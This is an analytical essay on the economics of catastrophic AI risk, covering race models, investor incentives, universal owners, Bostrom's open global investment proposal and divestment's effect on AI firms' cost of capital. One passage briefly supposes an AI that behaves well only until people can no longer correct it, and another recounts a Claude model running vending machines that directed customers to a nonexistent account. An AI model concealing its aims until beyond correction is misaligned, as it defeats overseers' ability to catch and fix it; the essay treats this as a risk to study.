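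One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) report of an interview with Jones. Jones thinks the right amount of safety spending is far above the current level. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a typical person would want to spend heavily on avoiding extinction, and in some cases would prefer that nobody developed such AI at all. These estimates depend on guesses about how well safety spending works, for which there is little evidence. But they don't assume altruism, and Jones's range for the danger is low compared with the 5% or 10% he reports as the median answers in a survey of AI researchers.

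No individual has the same reason to pay. Suppose a programme costing 1% of GDP, or about $860 per American, every year for ten years cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. Each person would pay $8,600 and get a benefit worth $10,000. But if one person paid $8,600 and the other 340 million paid nothing, that person would get a benefit worth roughly three-thousandths of a cent.

### Why competitors race towards a shared disaster

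Miller's claim that another company would build AGI anyway depends on how the companies behave. If they feared the catastrophe enough to hold back, stopping one might mean that nobody built it. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that under certain conditions no catastrophe is large enough to make competitors hold back.

Tan models two competitors who are each close to deploying AGI. He mostly has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning also applies to companies. The one that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the two share a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a fraction S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

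Leader: (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × πV − (1 − π) × D

Each competitor compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S) × πV is greater than I.

Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs $100 billion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side $10 trillion. If the AGI is safe, whoever deployed it first takes the whole prize, worth $1 trillion. The leader can then expect to lose $1.3 trillion, but the follower can expect to lose $2 trillion, so each side tries to deploy first. If the catastrophe were twice as costly, the expected losses would be $3.3 trillion and $4 trillion, and leading would still be $700 billion better.

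With these numbers, each side will race for any prize above $125 billion, though deploying gives the leader a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above about $2.6 trillion. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the prize needed to justify the danger grows while the prize at which the competitors will race stays the same. If the two sides decided jointly and counted both their losses, they would wait unless the prize exceeded $5.1 trillion.

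The same cancellation lets Miller's investor ignore death. When q is zero, the investor has a 90% chance of losing L whether or not they fund Plan B, so L doesn't affect the decision. Tan's competitors count the full loss from the catastrophe, as a careful investor might, but it doesn't affect their decisions either.

This result depends on Tan's assumption that if one side waits, the other deploys at the same moment the first would have, with the same chance of disaster. Waiting therefore adds no safety. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive as long as its enemy fears retaliation. Waiting then avoids the catastrophe, so the harm from a war counts against attacking, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

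An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that AI could work like the standoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The essay adds the possibility that neither side builds advanced AI, in which case no one gains or loses anything. A side that expects the other to hold back then has to choose between that safe outcome and a gamble that could end in winning or in catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the gamble isn't worth taking once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Above the limit, neither side has any reason to break an agreement to hold back, as long as it can be sure the other is keeping to it.

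In the example with the $1 trillion prize, deploying costs the leader an expected $1.3 trillion, while nothing happens if both sides wait. So Tan and the essay disagree about whether competitors can trust each other to wait. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, because the race is already under way and each side expects the other to accelerate. The essay agrees that verification is the hard part.

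Restraint might also help if AGI is inevitable. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and that hurrying makes it more dangerous. Slowing down therefore makes the outcome safer, and cooperation becomes more stable once both countries believe the drawbacks of hurrying outweigh the advantage of being first.

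Tan's competitors also race because second place is worth almost nothing. If second place were worth a quarter of the prize, the value at which they start to race would double to $250 billion. With an equal split, they would have no reason to race. Several AI companies now sell similar products to the same customers, and if that continues after AGI, coming second might not be a disaster for a company or its shareholders.

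Believing that you are safer than your rival makes the race worse. Suppose one side in the example thinks its own AGI has an 85% chance of being safe, against 80% for the other's. The danger no longer cancels out and now counts in favour of deploying first. The five-point difference is worth $500 billion to that side, and would be worth more if the catastrophe were larger. Jones told Gilson about a similar attitude, in which an AI company tells itself that "whatever happens is going to happen" if it slows down, and that it may be safer than the others, so it should stay in the race. A selfish investor who believed a company's claim to be safer could fund it partly for their own protection. If every company's investors believed this about their own company, most of them would be wrong, and their money would speed up the race.

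It can be hard to tell even whether more money makes a catastrophe more or less likely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the chance that the AGI is catastrophic, depending on the size of the market. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

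Whether restraint can last also depends on what the investors believe. Suppose Plan B needs at least $5 billion, no other company could take its place, and a million investors with $10,000 each have agreed to refuse. One who breaks the agreement gains nothing, because the project can't start with $10,000, so self-interest alone could keep everyone refusing. But the agreement fails if half a million of them don't believe in the Balrog, because their money is enough to open the mine and the others then do better by buying in. Miller mentions the disbelievers only in passing, though they may matter most to the outcome.

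## The case that owners restrain dangerous development

Miller's first argument only works if a company could destroy the value of money by itself. In his comment on Miller's chapter, Robin Hanson doubted that any company could. He objected that Miller imagines a single public company, one whose shares anyone can buy, developing an entire AI system in one go and succeeding so fast that nobody else can react.

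### An industry of small contributors

Hanson told Muehlhauser that he instead expected a whole AI industry, in which each company would compete with several others to make a small part of the product. Each innovation would add only a small fraction to what that part can do.

The "evil" plan wouldn't work in such an industry. A company that makes one component can't make the world end in the cases where the company would otherwise have failed harmlessly. If its component is bad, customers buy someone else's and the investors lose their money. The industry as a whole might still cause a catastrophe, but every company's shares would become worthless at the same time, so investors would have no reason to prefer a reckless company to a careful one.

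Miller conceded to Muehlhauser that his own analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion, or "Foom", sufficiently unlikely. He also accepted that an explosion would break sharply with all past technology, so the "outside view", which means forecasting from similar past cases, favours Hanson's position. But he still thought the chance of an explosion was significant. Muehlhauser added that the outside view depends on which cases count as similar. Yudkowsky, for instance, looks at the evolution of human ancestors and their brains, and thinks it points towards an explosion.

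In Miller's rule, dangerous shares look attractive because the investor divides the expected return by the probability that money keeps its value. The size of this effect depends on how likely a Foom is. A 50% chance doubles the return, a 10% chance raises it by 11%, and a 1% chance raises it by about 1%. At 1%, investors would change their minds only about a project that was already almost worth funding.

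But a 1% chance of extinction is still a terrible risk, and a small investor has no reason to take it into account. The industry Hanson describes strengthens Miller's other argument, because if hundreds of companies each add a little to the danger, an investor in one of them has even less effect on the risk. So Hanson gives good reasons to think that investors won't seek out danger, but not that they will prevent it.

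Today's industry has some features of each picture. Several companies sell competing models. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, cited survey data from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%. OpenAI disputed the figures. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios put Anthropic ahead but said its lead might not last and that no company was likely to take the whole market.

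All of that supports Hanson. But each leading developer trains a complete general-purpose model rather than a small part of a product. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on AI that builds better AI, which is how Miller's Foom begins. Hanson and Miller disagree mostly about how fast that process would be, and we can't tell from the existence of many competitors whether it would take days or decades.

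### Owners who run the company

Hanson also thought that private companies were more likely than public ones to attempt an ambitious, risky AI project. He wrote that public companies mostly make investments that poorly informed speculators can feel confident about. Private companies made 54.5% of US business investment in buildings, equipment and similar assets in 2007, and they seemed 3.5 times as responsive to new opportunities as public ones.

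In 83.2% of private companies, a controlling shareholder is also the manager, according to Hanson's figures. Such a person can consider both the value of their shares and what life would be like if money lost its value. They would prefer utopia to extinction, even though their shares would be worthless in both. Hanson concluded that if public companies' neglect of these futures is a problem, we might prefer private companies to do the research.

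This owner can stop their own company, but that prevents the catastrophe only if a rival wouldn't cause it anyway. Suppose a founder has $10 billion in a company that is following Plan B, with its 90% chance of extinction, and values their life and everything else they own at another $10 billion. On the same assumptions as before, the founder should stop only if there is more than a 34% chance that stopping would keep the project from going ahead anywhere. A founder who was two-thirds sure that a rival would take over would be close to indifferent between stopping and continuing, and a founder who was more certain would continue.

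Several AI companies now combine public shareholders with the kind of control that Hanson associated with private companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, although a few people hold controlling stakes. Anthropic was still private when he wrote, but Mowshowitz concluded from the filing for its public offering that its founders would largely run it indefinitely.

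Anthropic's founders should be a good test of Hanson's idea because they take the danger seriously. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic won't slow down on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any other restraint to apply to the whole industry.

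Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company is "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that safety work makes this harder (Fortune, 2026). One would expect such pressure both from owners who fear a catastrophe but think their rivals would carry on without them and from owners who mostly want to win.

### What customers will pay for

An AI that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so owners can profit from some safety work even if they never think about human extinction. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety, but its title describes Anthropic, his present company, as betting that safety can be a winning strategy.

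Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses want. Like safety researchers, businesses care whether a model follows human intentions and why it produces a particular output. Kate Jensen, who had run Anthropic's sales, summed this up as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" The software company Salesforce said that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure.

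Amodei also thinks the type of customer matters. A company that earns its money from advertising has a reason to make its products addictive, because it earns more when people keep looking at them. A business that buys an AI to prepare clinical reports just wants the reports done properly.

Miller's investors would gladly pay for this kind of safety because it raises the chance of Riches. But customers can reward a developer only for fixing faults they notice.

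Customers can force a developer to fix a fault that shows up in everyday use, hurts the person who is paying, and leaves them time to find another supplier. Anthropic and a testing company, Andon Labs, let a Claude model run the vending machines at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. It offered a 25% discount to all Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. It also told people to pay into an account that didn't exist and stocked up on tungsten cubes. A shopkeeper paying for such a model would soon notice the missing money and cancel the subscription, and the developer would have to fix the model or lose sales.

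The argument is less simple when the harm falls on strangers. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Customers may still care a bit. Kahn reports that many of them like that Claude is harder to push into giving instructions for such weapons, presumably because businesses such as banks don't want their own chatbots to provide them.

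Customers can do nothing about an AI that behaves well only until people can no longer correct it. Before that point, its record would look as good as a safe system's, and afterwards nobody could switch to another system. A developer that spent a year making sure its AI wasn't like this would not sell more because of it, and might lose customers to a faster rival.

Research that customers pay for could still help with hidden dangers. A method for seeing why a model gave a wrong answer might also reveal that it was planning something. But if a developer simply trains a model until the complaints stop, the developer learns only how the model behaves in situations where customers have used it. A model that seems reliable will also get more important work, so a hidden fault could do more harm.

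Anthropic's sales also don't show how much businesses would pay for safety. Kahn thinks Claude wins customers largely because it performs better, particularly at coding. The design company Figma chose it for a new product because of the code it wrote, but kept using OpenAI's and Google's models elsewhere. Looking safe also has commercial value. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's safety-first image reassures corporate buyers, but suggested that Amodei's constant talk of danger might be part of the problem. A company in that position has a reason to seem careful and to say less about what it fears.

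Shareholders might pay for precautions that customers won't. Suppose a company has a million equal shareholders and is considering a $100 million test for hidden dangers. The test would cost each shareholder $100. If they each value their life at $10 million, the test is worth it to them if it lowers their chance of dying by at least 1 in 100,000. No shareholder would buy the test alone, but when the company pays for it, none of them can avoid contributing. So people selfish enough to buy shares in a dangerous company might still vote to make it safer.

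Large shareholders would be harder to persuade. Someone who owned a tenth of the company would pay $10 million for the same protection, and would refuse unless they valued their life far more highly. And the test protects nobody if a rival then causes the same catastrophe.

### Owners of the whole economy

Some investors own shares in the rivals as well. The pension fund that held a tenth of Alder Dyes and a tenth of the fish farm wanted Alder to avoid spills purely for the sake of the fund's own returns. Academics call diversified owners like this "universal owners".

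*Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) divides the theory into two claims. The first is that these owners should use their influence to reduce a market-wide risk whenever the benefit to the rest of their portfolio exceeds the cost, even if one of their companies earns less as a result. The second is that they are able to do so. The paper uses an example from the legal scholar Madison Condon, in which an investor owns both oil companies, which cause climate change, and food companies, which suffer from it. Cutting the oil companies' emissions could make the investor richer overall.

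Some people who worry about catastrophes support the theory. Quigley (2019), in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene*, argues that pension funds, endowments and sovereign wealth funds get most of their returns from the performance of the whole market, so they have a reason to protect the economy from rare disasters. Railpen, a British pension manager, describes itself as a universal owner and says it has a duty to understand and act on risks to its portfolio, including those from AI. Alex Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, goes further. He thinks large diversified owners are the only ones able to impose the necessary limits on AI where governments can't agree, and he wants them to demand standardised disclosures from companies through a neutral nonprofit.

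Owning competing companies could remove an investor's motive to race. Axios expects most institutional investors to hold, in effect, a small stake in every big AI company. In the example based on Tan's model, two competitors raced even though both could expect to lose money. Someone who owned both would bear both losses, $3.3 trillion in all, if either deployed its AGI, and would lose nothing if both waited. This owner would gain nothing from one company beating the other, since the winnings and losses would end up in the same portfolio. An owner with enough influence would therefore make both companies wait.

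But if the expected profits from AGI were larger, the same owner might want both companies to go ahead. If AGI would either double the value of everything a fund owns or wipe it out, a fund that cared only about expected returns would accept any chance of ruin below 50%. That is far more risk than the more risk-averse people in Jones's model would accept. The fund's accounts would include the loss of its members' pensions but leave out the loss of their lives.

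Gosling stresses that the theory is purely financial. In most countries, funds can't sacrifice their clients' returns for other goals without a clear mandate. Members who wanted their fund to protect their lives even if that lowered their pensions would generally have to tell it to do so.

#### The lessons of climate change

Researchers have studied how diversified owners respond to climate change, and many of those whose work Gosling surveys are unimpressed. Some of their doubts are about incentives. Roberto Tallarita found that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, with over half the world's people, account for only 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. Investors in those funds therefore have little financial reason to care what happens there. They also discount distant losses heavily. At a discount rate of 7% a year, $100 of damage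 in 30 years counts as $13 today.

These objections apply unevenly to AI. Extinction would destroy revenues everywhere, so it wouldn't matter where the fund's companies made their money. Discounting would also matter less if AGI came within a few years. But both objections apply to lesser harms. An AI-assisted attack on a poor country's hospitals, for example, would barely affect a large Western fund.

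Asset managers are a further problem. Quigley argues that their incentives conflict with those of the pension funds that hire them, so the funds end up financing conduct that damages their own long-term interests. Dorothy Lund thinks the largest managers mainly want to please their clients, which makes them reluctant to get ahead of public opinion. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani question whether these managers have the incentives or the competence to do the job, and suspect that they may care more about marketing than results.

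Company law limits even a determined owner. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock point out that directors owe their duties to their own company. Alder's directors can't easily justify giving up profit to protect a fish farm that one of their shareholders also owns. They can refuse a dangerous process because a spill would ruin Alder, but Alder's loss is only part of the damage a spill would do. Directors of AI companies can more easily justify giving up profit when the danger is extinction, because extinction would be as bad for their company as for any other.

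Gosling applied his two claims to the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C and found problems with both. He was unsure whether reaching the goal would maximise investors' returns, and the evidence suggested that investors could do little to bring it about. If public companies cut their emissions, private and state-owned ones may produce more. A research review by Kölbel and colleagues, which Gosling cites, found that most methods of sustainable investing have limited real-world effects. Talking to companies directly was among the better-supported methods.

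Gosling thinks that funds can pursue modest climate goals without breaching their duties to clients, because runaway warming would do extreme harm. A fund could use similar reasoning to press AI companies for measures such as outside testing, which costs them much less than halting their work.

Diversified owners can also reach the main AI developers more easily than the main sources of climate change, because a few companies build the most capable systems, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost everywhere. An owner could talk to all the leading American developers in a week. It would have much less influence over the Chinese companies that, as Kahn noted, were already giving away powerful coding models. And an agreement among American competitors to slow down might break antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition. Friedman argues that his compact avoids this problem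 because it would only standardise disclosure, but a compact that doesn't coordinate what companies do won't stop them racing.

So far, owners have mostly been learning what they could do. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, and found that people working on AI governance pay little attention to investors. PRI, a UN-backed network for responsible investment, reported that investors were largely absent from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Some investors do use their votes. Majority Action (2026) counted eight AI-related shareholder proposals in 2025 that won over 20% of the independent vote.

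### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes widening ownership of the companies that build AGI, so that the people and governments who have to live with it could also be shareholders. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, sell shares worldwide, and follow rules set by a government. He thinks the industry already resembles this model and that governments should be wary of moving away from it, for example by nationalising AI companies.

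Anyone could buy ordinary shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could each buy up to perhaps 20%. Some shares would carry extra votes, and the company could reserve these for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Ideally, charities whose mission is to benefit all of humanity would own a significant portion. The company's charter would provide for stronger oversight, such as more frequent board meetings, and could make it a public benefit corporation, which gives directors more freedom to put other goals ahead of profit.

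Bostrom expects these owners to care about more than their dividends, because AGI might change the world so much that it affects them in ways unrelated to profit. He therefore thinks the company would pay more attention to their other interests than companies usually do. This is compatible with Miller's view, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two are about different decisions. Investors can ignore the futures in which a share would be worthless when they decide whether to buy it, but they still have strong reason to avoid those futures when they vote on what the company does.

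However, the people who own most of the shares may not have most of the votes. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share has one vote, and each share in the top class, which might go to the founders, has 1,000. If the founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but his model permits this outcome.

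The shareholders also wouldn't be much like the public. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, compared with about 0.96 for an AGI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. By this measure, his model spreads ownership more equally than nationalisation would, but it still gives rich people most of the control.

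Rich people might also want AGI sooner than others do. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a later paper by Bostrom, on the best time to develop superintelligence for people alive today, as a case for cautious acceleration. People who expect AGI to cure ageing have a selfish reason to hurry, especially if they are old or ill. In Jones's model, too, people would accept much more danger from an AI that also halved the death rate. Giving shareholders more power would therefore make companies safer only if shareholders feared a catastrophe more than they wanted a cure.

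#### What is left to governments

Bostrom says his model relies on government rules as well as ownership. The host government would set safety standards and monitor the companies. It could block a dangerous product, or stop companies from developing more advanced models until they met its requirements. A project would in effect need the consent of both the company and the government.

The model relies most on the government when several companies are competing. One might decline to build something harmful, but Bostrom accepts that another may then build it for the profit. A single company with a large lead could pause to test new safeguards and still stay ahead. Creating such a company would take further government action, such as licensing only one developer or waiving antitrust rules so that one company could buy its rivals. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company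 or many.

He also warns that ordinary lawmaking would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. Officials might have to meet the company regularly or work inside it, and much would depend on the judgement of the people in charge. If Miller is right about the speed of a Foom, shareholder meetings would be too slow, as would legislation.

Other countries would have a little less reason to race if they owned part of the leading company. Bostrom doesn't think this would currently be enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, but it might be enough if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous.

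Under Bostrom's model, governments would also promise not to seize the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them, because otherwise investors wouldn't trust the arrangement. Bostrom counts it as an advantage that powerful people who owned shares would oppose confiscation. These shareholders might also oppose expensive safety rules for the same reason.

#### Rewarding those who raised the risk

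Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had refused an early chance to invest in Anthropic because of the danger, objected that Bostrom's proposal seemed to legitimise giving the founders and early investors of AGI companies enormous wealth, or extra influence over the whole future. Dai thinks these people have raised the risk of human extinction, and that rewarding them is therefore unfair and creates bad incentives.

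Bostrom replied that the economy doesn't generally pay people according to their effect on the risk of extinction. Those who invested their time and money did so under the existing rules. He thinks there should be a presumption against taking the proceeds away afterwards, and that praise and blame might be a better response. He said governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, perhaps by an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, but a rate close to 100% would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with his model.

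This is a reasonable answer to the fairness complaint, at least for people who have already invested. It does less to change incentives, because people deciding whether to fund the next dangerous project will see that the last investors kept their money. A 10% tax on the investors' gains would lower Plan B's return from 7.5 to 6.8, still far above the 1.1 they could get elsewhere. They would turn the plan down only if the tax took more than 91% of their gains.

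## Whether withholding money slows an AI company

Miller expects investors who refuse to fund a dangerous company to achieve almost nothing, partly because others will invest in their place. If the company's shares already trade, refusing to invest can slow the company only by lowering the share price, which raises its cost of capital and makes fewer projects worth funding. Finance researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly by looking at investors who avoid polluting companies.

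### How far the price falls

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, conclude that selling shares in harmful companies is unlikely to change what those companies do. In their model, when some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares, the others have to hold more of them, and they want a higher return for holding a lopsided portfolio. But if dirty and clean shares mostly rise and fall together, that portfolio is hardly riskier than a balanced one, so a tiny increase in return is enough.

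Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) set out the formula in slides on the same paper. The boycott raises the cost of capital of dirty companies, compared with clean ones, by about:

6% × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

The 6% is the extra return that shares have historically earned over safe assets. V is the fraction of the stock market made up of dirty companies, γ (gamma) is the fraction of investors' wealth that avoids them, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between dirty and clean shares. For the United States, they put V at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93. With these values, the boycott raises the return that dirty companies need by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If Alder Dyes needed a 10% return before the boycott, it would need 10.0044% afterwards.

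If investors holding a third of all wealth joined the boycott, the effect would still be only 10.6 basis points. By the formula, investors holding about 82% would have to join for it to reach a full percentage point.

AI shares might be harder to replace in a portfolio than the shares of polluters. Suppose AI developers make up a quarter of the market, their correlation with other shares is 0.8, and a tenth of investors refuse to own them. The formula then gives an effect of 6 basis points. If AI shares were also one and a half times as volatile as the market, the effect would still be only about 13 basis points.

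Berk and van Binsbergen also tested their prediction on companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible American companies between 2002 and 2021. Joining raised a company's share price by 0.24%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But the largest fund tracking such an index held $12 billion in 2021, or about 0.03% of the value of the companies in it. Unless many other investors followed the same list, joining it would barely have changed demand for a company's shares, so the small price change is weaker evidence than it looks.

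Other economists find that prices respond much more strongly to flows of money. Gabaix and Koijen (2023), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimate that each $1 investors move from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5.

The reason is that many funds follow fixed rules. Suppose savers move $100 out of bonds and into a fund that must keep 80% of its money in shares and already owns every share there is. The fund tries to buy $80 of shares, but there are none left to buy, so it only bids up the price. That makes its existing shares worth more, and the fund grows, so it has to try to buy again. It stops when its shares have risen by $400, five times the amount it first tried to buy. The fund has then grown by $500, including the $100 in cash, and 80% of that increase is in shares.

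Good economic news makes investors buy shares and also raises prices directly, so simply comparing purchases with prices would be misleading. Gabaix and Koijen therefore isolated the buying and selling specific to one large group of investors, such as pension funds, and measured how the whole market moved in response. Using quarterly American data from 1993 to 2018, they got estimates between 4.7 and 5.9, with standard errors of a little over 1. By contrast, when they asked two groups of economists how far a $1 billion purchase would move the market, the median answer in both was zero.

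### Why the two results differ

The two papers are partly about different trades. Gabaix and Koijen study people moving money between bonds and shares, which are poor substitutes for each other. Someone who sells AI shares will probably buy other shares, and such a swap affects prices less. The studies that Gabaix and Koijen review suggest that buying 1% of a single company raises its price by about 1%. For broad groups, such as small companies or cheap ones, the figure is closer to 5%. The figure for AI developers as a group is probably somewhere in between.

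The papers also make different assumptions about the remaining investors. Berk and van Binsbergen assume they buy whatever offers a good return for its risk. Gabaix and Koijen assume many of them don't, either because their rules prevent it or because they don't bother.

Even a large fall in share price can mean a small rise in the cost of capital. Suppose a company pays dividends worth 4% of its share price each year. If the price falls by 20% and investors expect the same dividends as before, a new buyer gets 5%, so the cost of capital rises by one percentage point. The table applies this calculation to both views, assuming the price stays down.

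| | Effect if 2% of shareholders sell | Sellers needed to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's formula | 0.44 basis points | 82% |
| Price falls 1% for each 1% sold | 8 basis points | 20% |
| Price falls 5% for each 1% sold | 44 basis points | 4% |

The estimates differ a hundredfold, though none of them makes a 2% boycott very costly. They matter more for a large coalition. If a fifth of all shareholders refused to own AI companies, the companies might hardly notice, or they might face a substantially higher cost of capital. (The last two rows would be lower for a young AI company, whose expected profits lie further in the future. If its dividends were worth only 1% of its price, a 20% fall would add just a quarter of a percentage point.)

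*How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (van Binsbergen, David and Opp, 2026) has since challenged the methods behind the larger estimates, pointing out that investors care about the price at which they can resell. Suppose a central bank promises to keep a share's price 1% higher for a year. Its owners have no reason to sell immediately, because they can get the higher price later. A researcher who saw them keep their shares might conclude that they ignore prices, even though they will sell quickly when the support is about to end. If investors trade daily and expect a price change to last two years, the standard method would find only 1/730 of their true responsiveness to price.

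Money may still affect prices. Van Binsbergen and colleagues find that a permanent purchase of shares could plausibly raise the market's value by twice the amount spent or more, even if every investor trades freely. Permanently refusing to own shares would presumably have the opposite effect. For single companies, Chaudhry (2026), in slides discussing their paper, puts the usual estimate at a 2% price rise for each 1% of shares bought, though this estimate comes from the literature that van Binsbergen and colleagues criticise.

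### From a lower price to fewer projects

A company can respond to a lower share price by selling more shares. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion in its public offering at $83 a share. If the price had been a fifth lower, it could have raised the same amount by selling about 276 million more shares. Its existing owners would have had a smaller part of the profits, but the company would have had as much to spend on chips.

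Managers might still decide that some projects were no longer worthwhile. Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2024), in *Climate Capitalists*, studied this using what companies told investors on conference calls about their cost of capital. Until 2016, greener and more polluting companies gave similar figures. Sustainable investing then grew rapidly, and between 2016 and 2023 the greener companies' figure averaged about one percentage point lower. That difference is more than 200 times the effect Berk and van Binsbergen calculated.

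Some large energy companies made the same distinction between their own divisions. Among 53 that published separate figures, the cost of capital was about one percentage point lower for renewable energy than for fossil fuels. Companies also promised to cut emissions by 10% more for each percentage point of difference between the two costs in their industry.

Gormsen and colleagues don't claim to have proved that sustainable investors caused the gap. The gap closely tracked the growth of sustainable funds, but two things that both rise for several years will often track each other. Investors may have come to see polluting companies as riskier because they expected stricter climate laws. Managers may also have overestimated how much their shareholders cared, in which case part of the boycott's effect came from that mistake.

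In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2026) examined 9,130 companies in 77 countries and separated what each promised on social and environmental issues from what it achieved. Among companies that were still changing, a stake for responsible investors that was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) larger was associated with a cost of equity 27.3 basis points lower. Companies that were already sustainable got no such benefit. If AI companies are similar, investors would do more by rewarding a developer that is improving its safety practices than by moving their money to one that already has good ones.

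Even raising the cost of capital by a full percentage point might not stop much AI work. A project that takes ten years to pay off has to return 2.6 times the investment if the cost of capital is 10%, and 2.8 times if it is 11%. The increase would rule out an ordinary data centre with thin profits. But people who expect AGI to return 15 times their money would carry on, and their projects are the ones that worry Miller.

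Berk and van Binsbergen also argue that refusing new funding to a profitable project achieves little, because plenty of other investors will provide it. An investor can make a real difference by funding a project that is worthwhile for society but unprofitable, since nobody else will pay for it. On this view, someone worried about AI should think less about which shares to avoid and more about paying for safety research that would otherwise not happen.

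### Late rounds and companies with their own income

OpenAI still depends on selling new shares, so refusing to buy them could affect it more directly. At the rate OpenAI expected to use up cash in 2026, $10,000 would last seven seconds, and the $30 billion that SoftBank promised in the spring would last eight months.

Other investors would replace some of what SoftBank withheld, but its withdrawal could also frighten them, since they might wonder what SoftBank knew. Lenders might ask for more collateral. The company could therefore lose less or more than the amount withheld.

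Large investors can also attach conditions. SoftBank agreed in April 2025 to invest $40 billion in OpenAI, and according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, part of this depended on the company restructuring. OpenAI did so that October. This is good evidence that one investor's money can matter even in a late round. But the condition required OpenAI to give up an unusual structure that made investors nervous, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions such as keeping a nonprofit in charge.

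OpenAI's difficulty in closing its $20 billion round in December suggests that a company can't always replace withheld money at the price it wants. But OpenAI could lower the price. Halving its valuation from $1.25 trillion would raise the stake that $20 billion buys from about 1.6% to 3.2%. Existing shareholders would dislike giving up another 1.6%, but they would surely prefer that to the company running out of money.

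Shareholders would find it much harder to deprive Alphabet of money, because they can't withhold what it earns from advertising and cloud computing. They could affect its plans only through the return its managers think they require. Gormsen and colleagues note that companies generally finance most of their investment from past profits, but that managers still compare each project with what the owners would want. If Alphabet's shares became very cheap, for example, it might do better by buying them back than by building another data centre. But managers who think their company's survival depends on AI will probably build the data centre anyway.

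However, Alphabet has lately been spending more than it takes in. It can borrow to cover the gap, and a high share price makes lenders more willing to lend, so its shareholders have some indirect effect on its spending.

Rich technology companies, which have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI, can also replace money that other investors withhold from AI start-ups. Even if pension funds and private savers all refused to fund these start-ups, they could still turn to the companies that sell them chips and computing power, which have their own reasons to want their customers to grow.

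### Anthropic's first investors

Refusing to invest should matter most when a company is new and has few backers. Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion, is an unusually good case to study because several of the people Anthropic approached thought AI might cause human extinction, and they made different choices about whether to invest.

Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want his investment to suggest that founding another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He had formed his opinion of Dario Amodei's views on safety from a private document Amodei had written. Dai also worried that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour. As he recalls, he wouldn't have had a vote, because small investors were to put their money into a separate vehicle whose manager would vote on their behalf.

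Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, invested in Anthropic. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that if he had refused, Anthropic would most likely have got the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. He thinks his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do well and leave him more to give.

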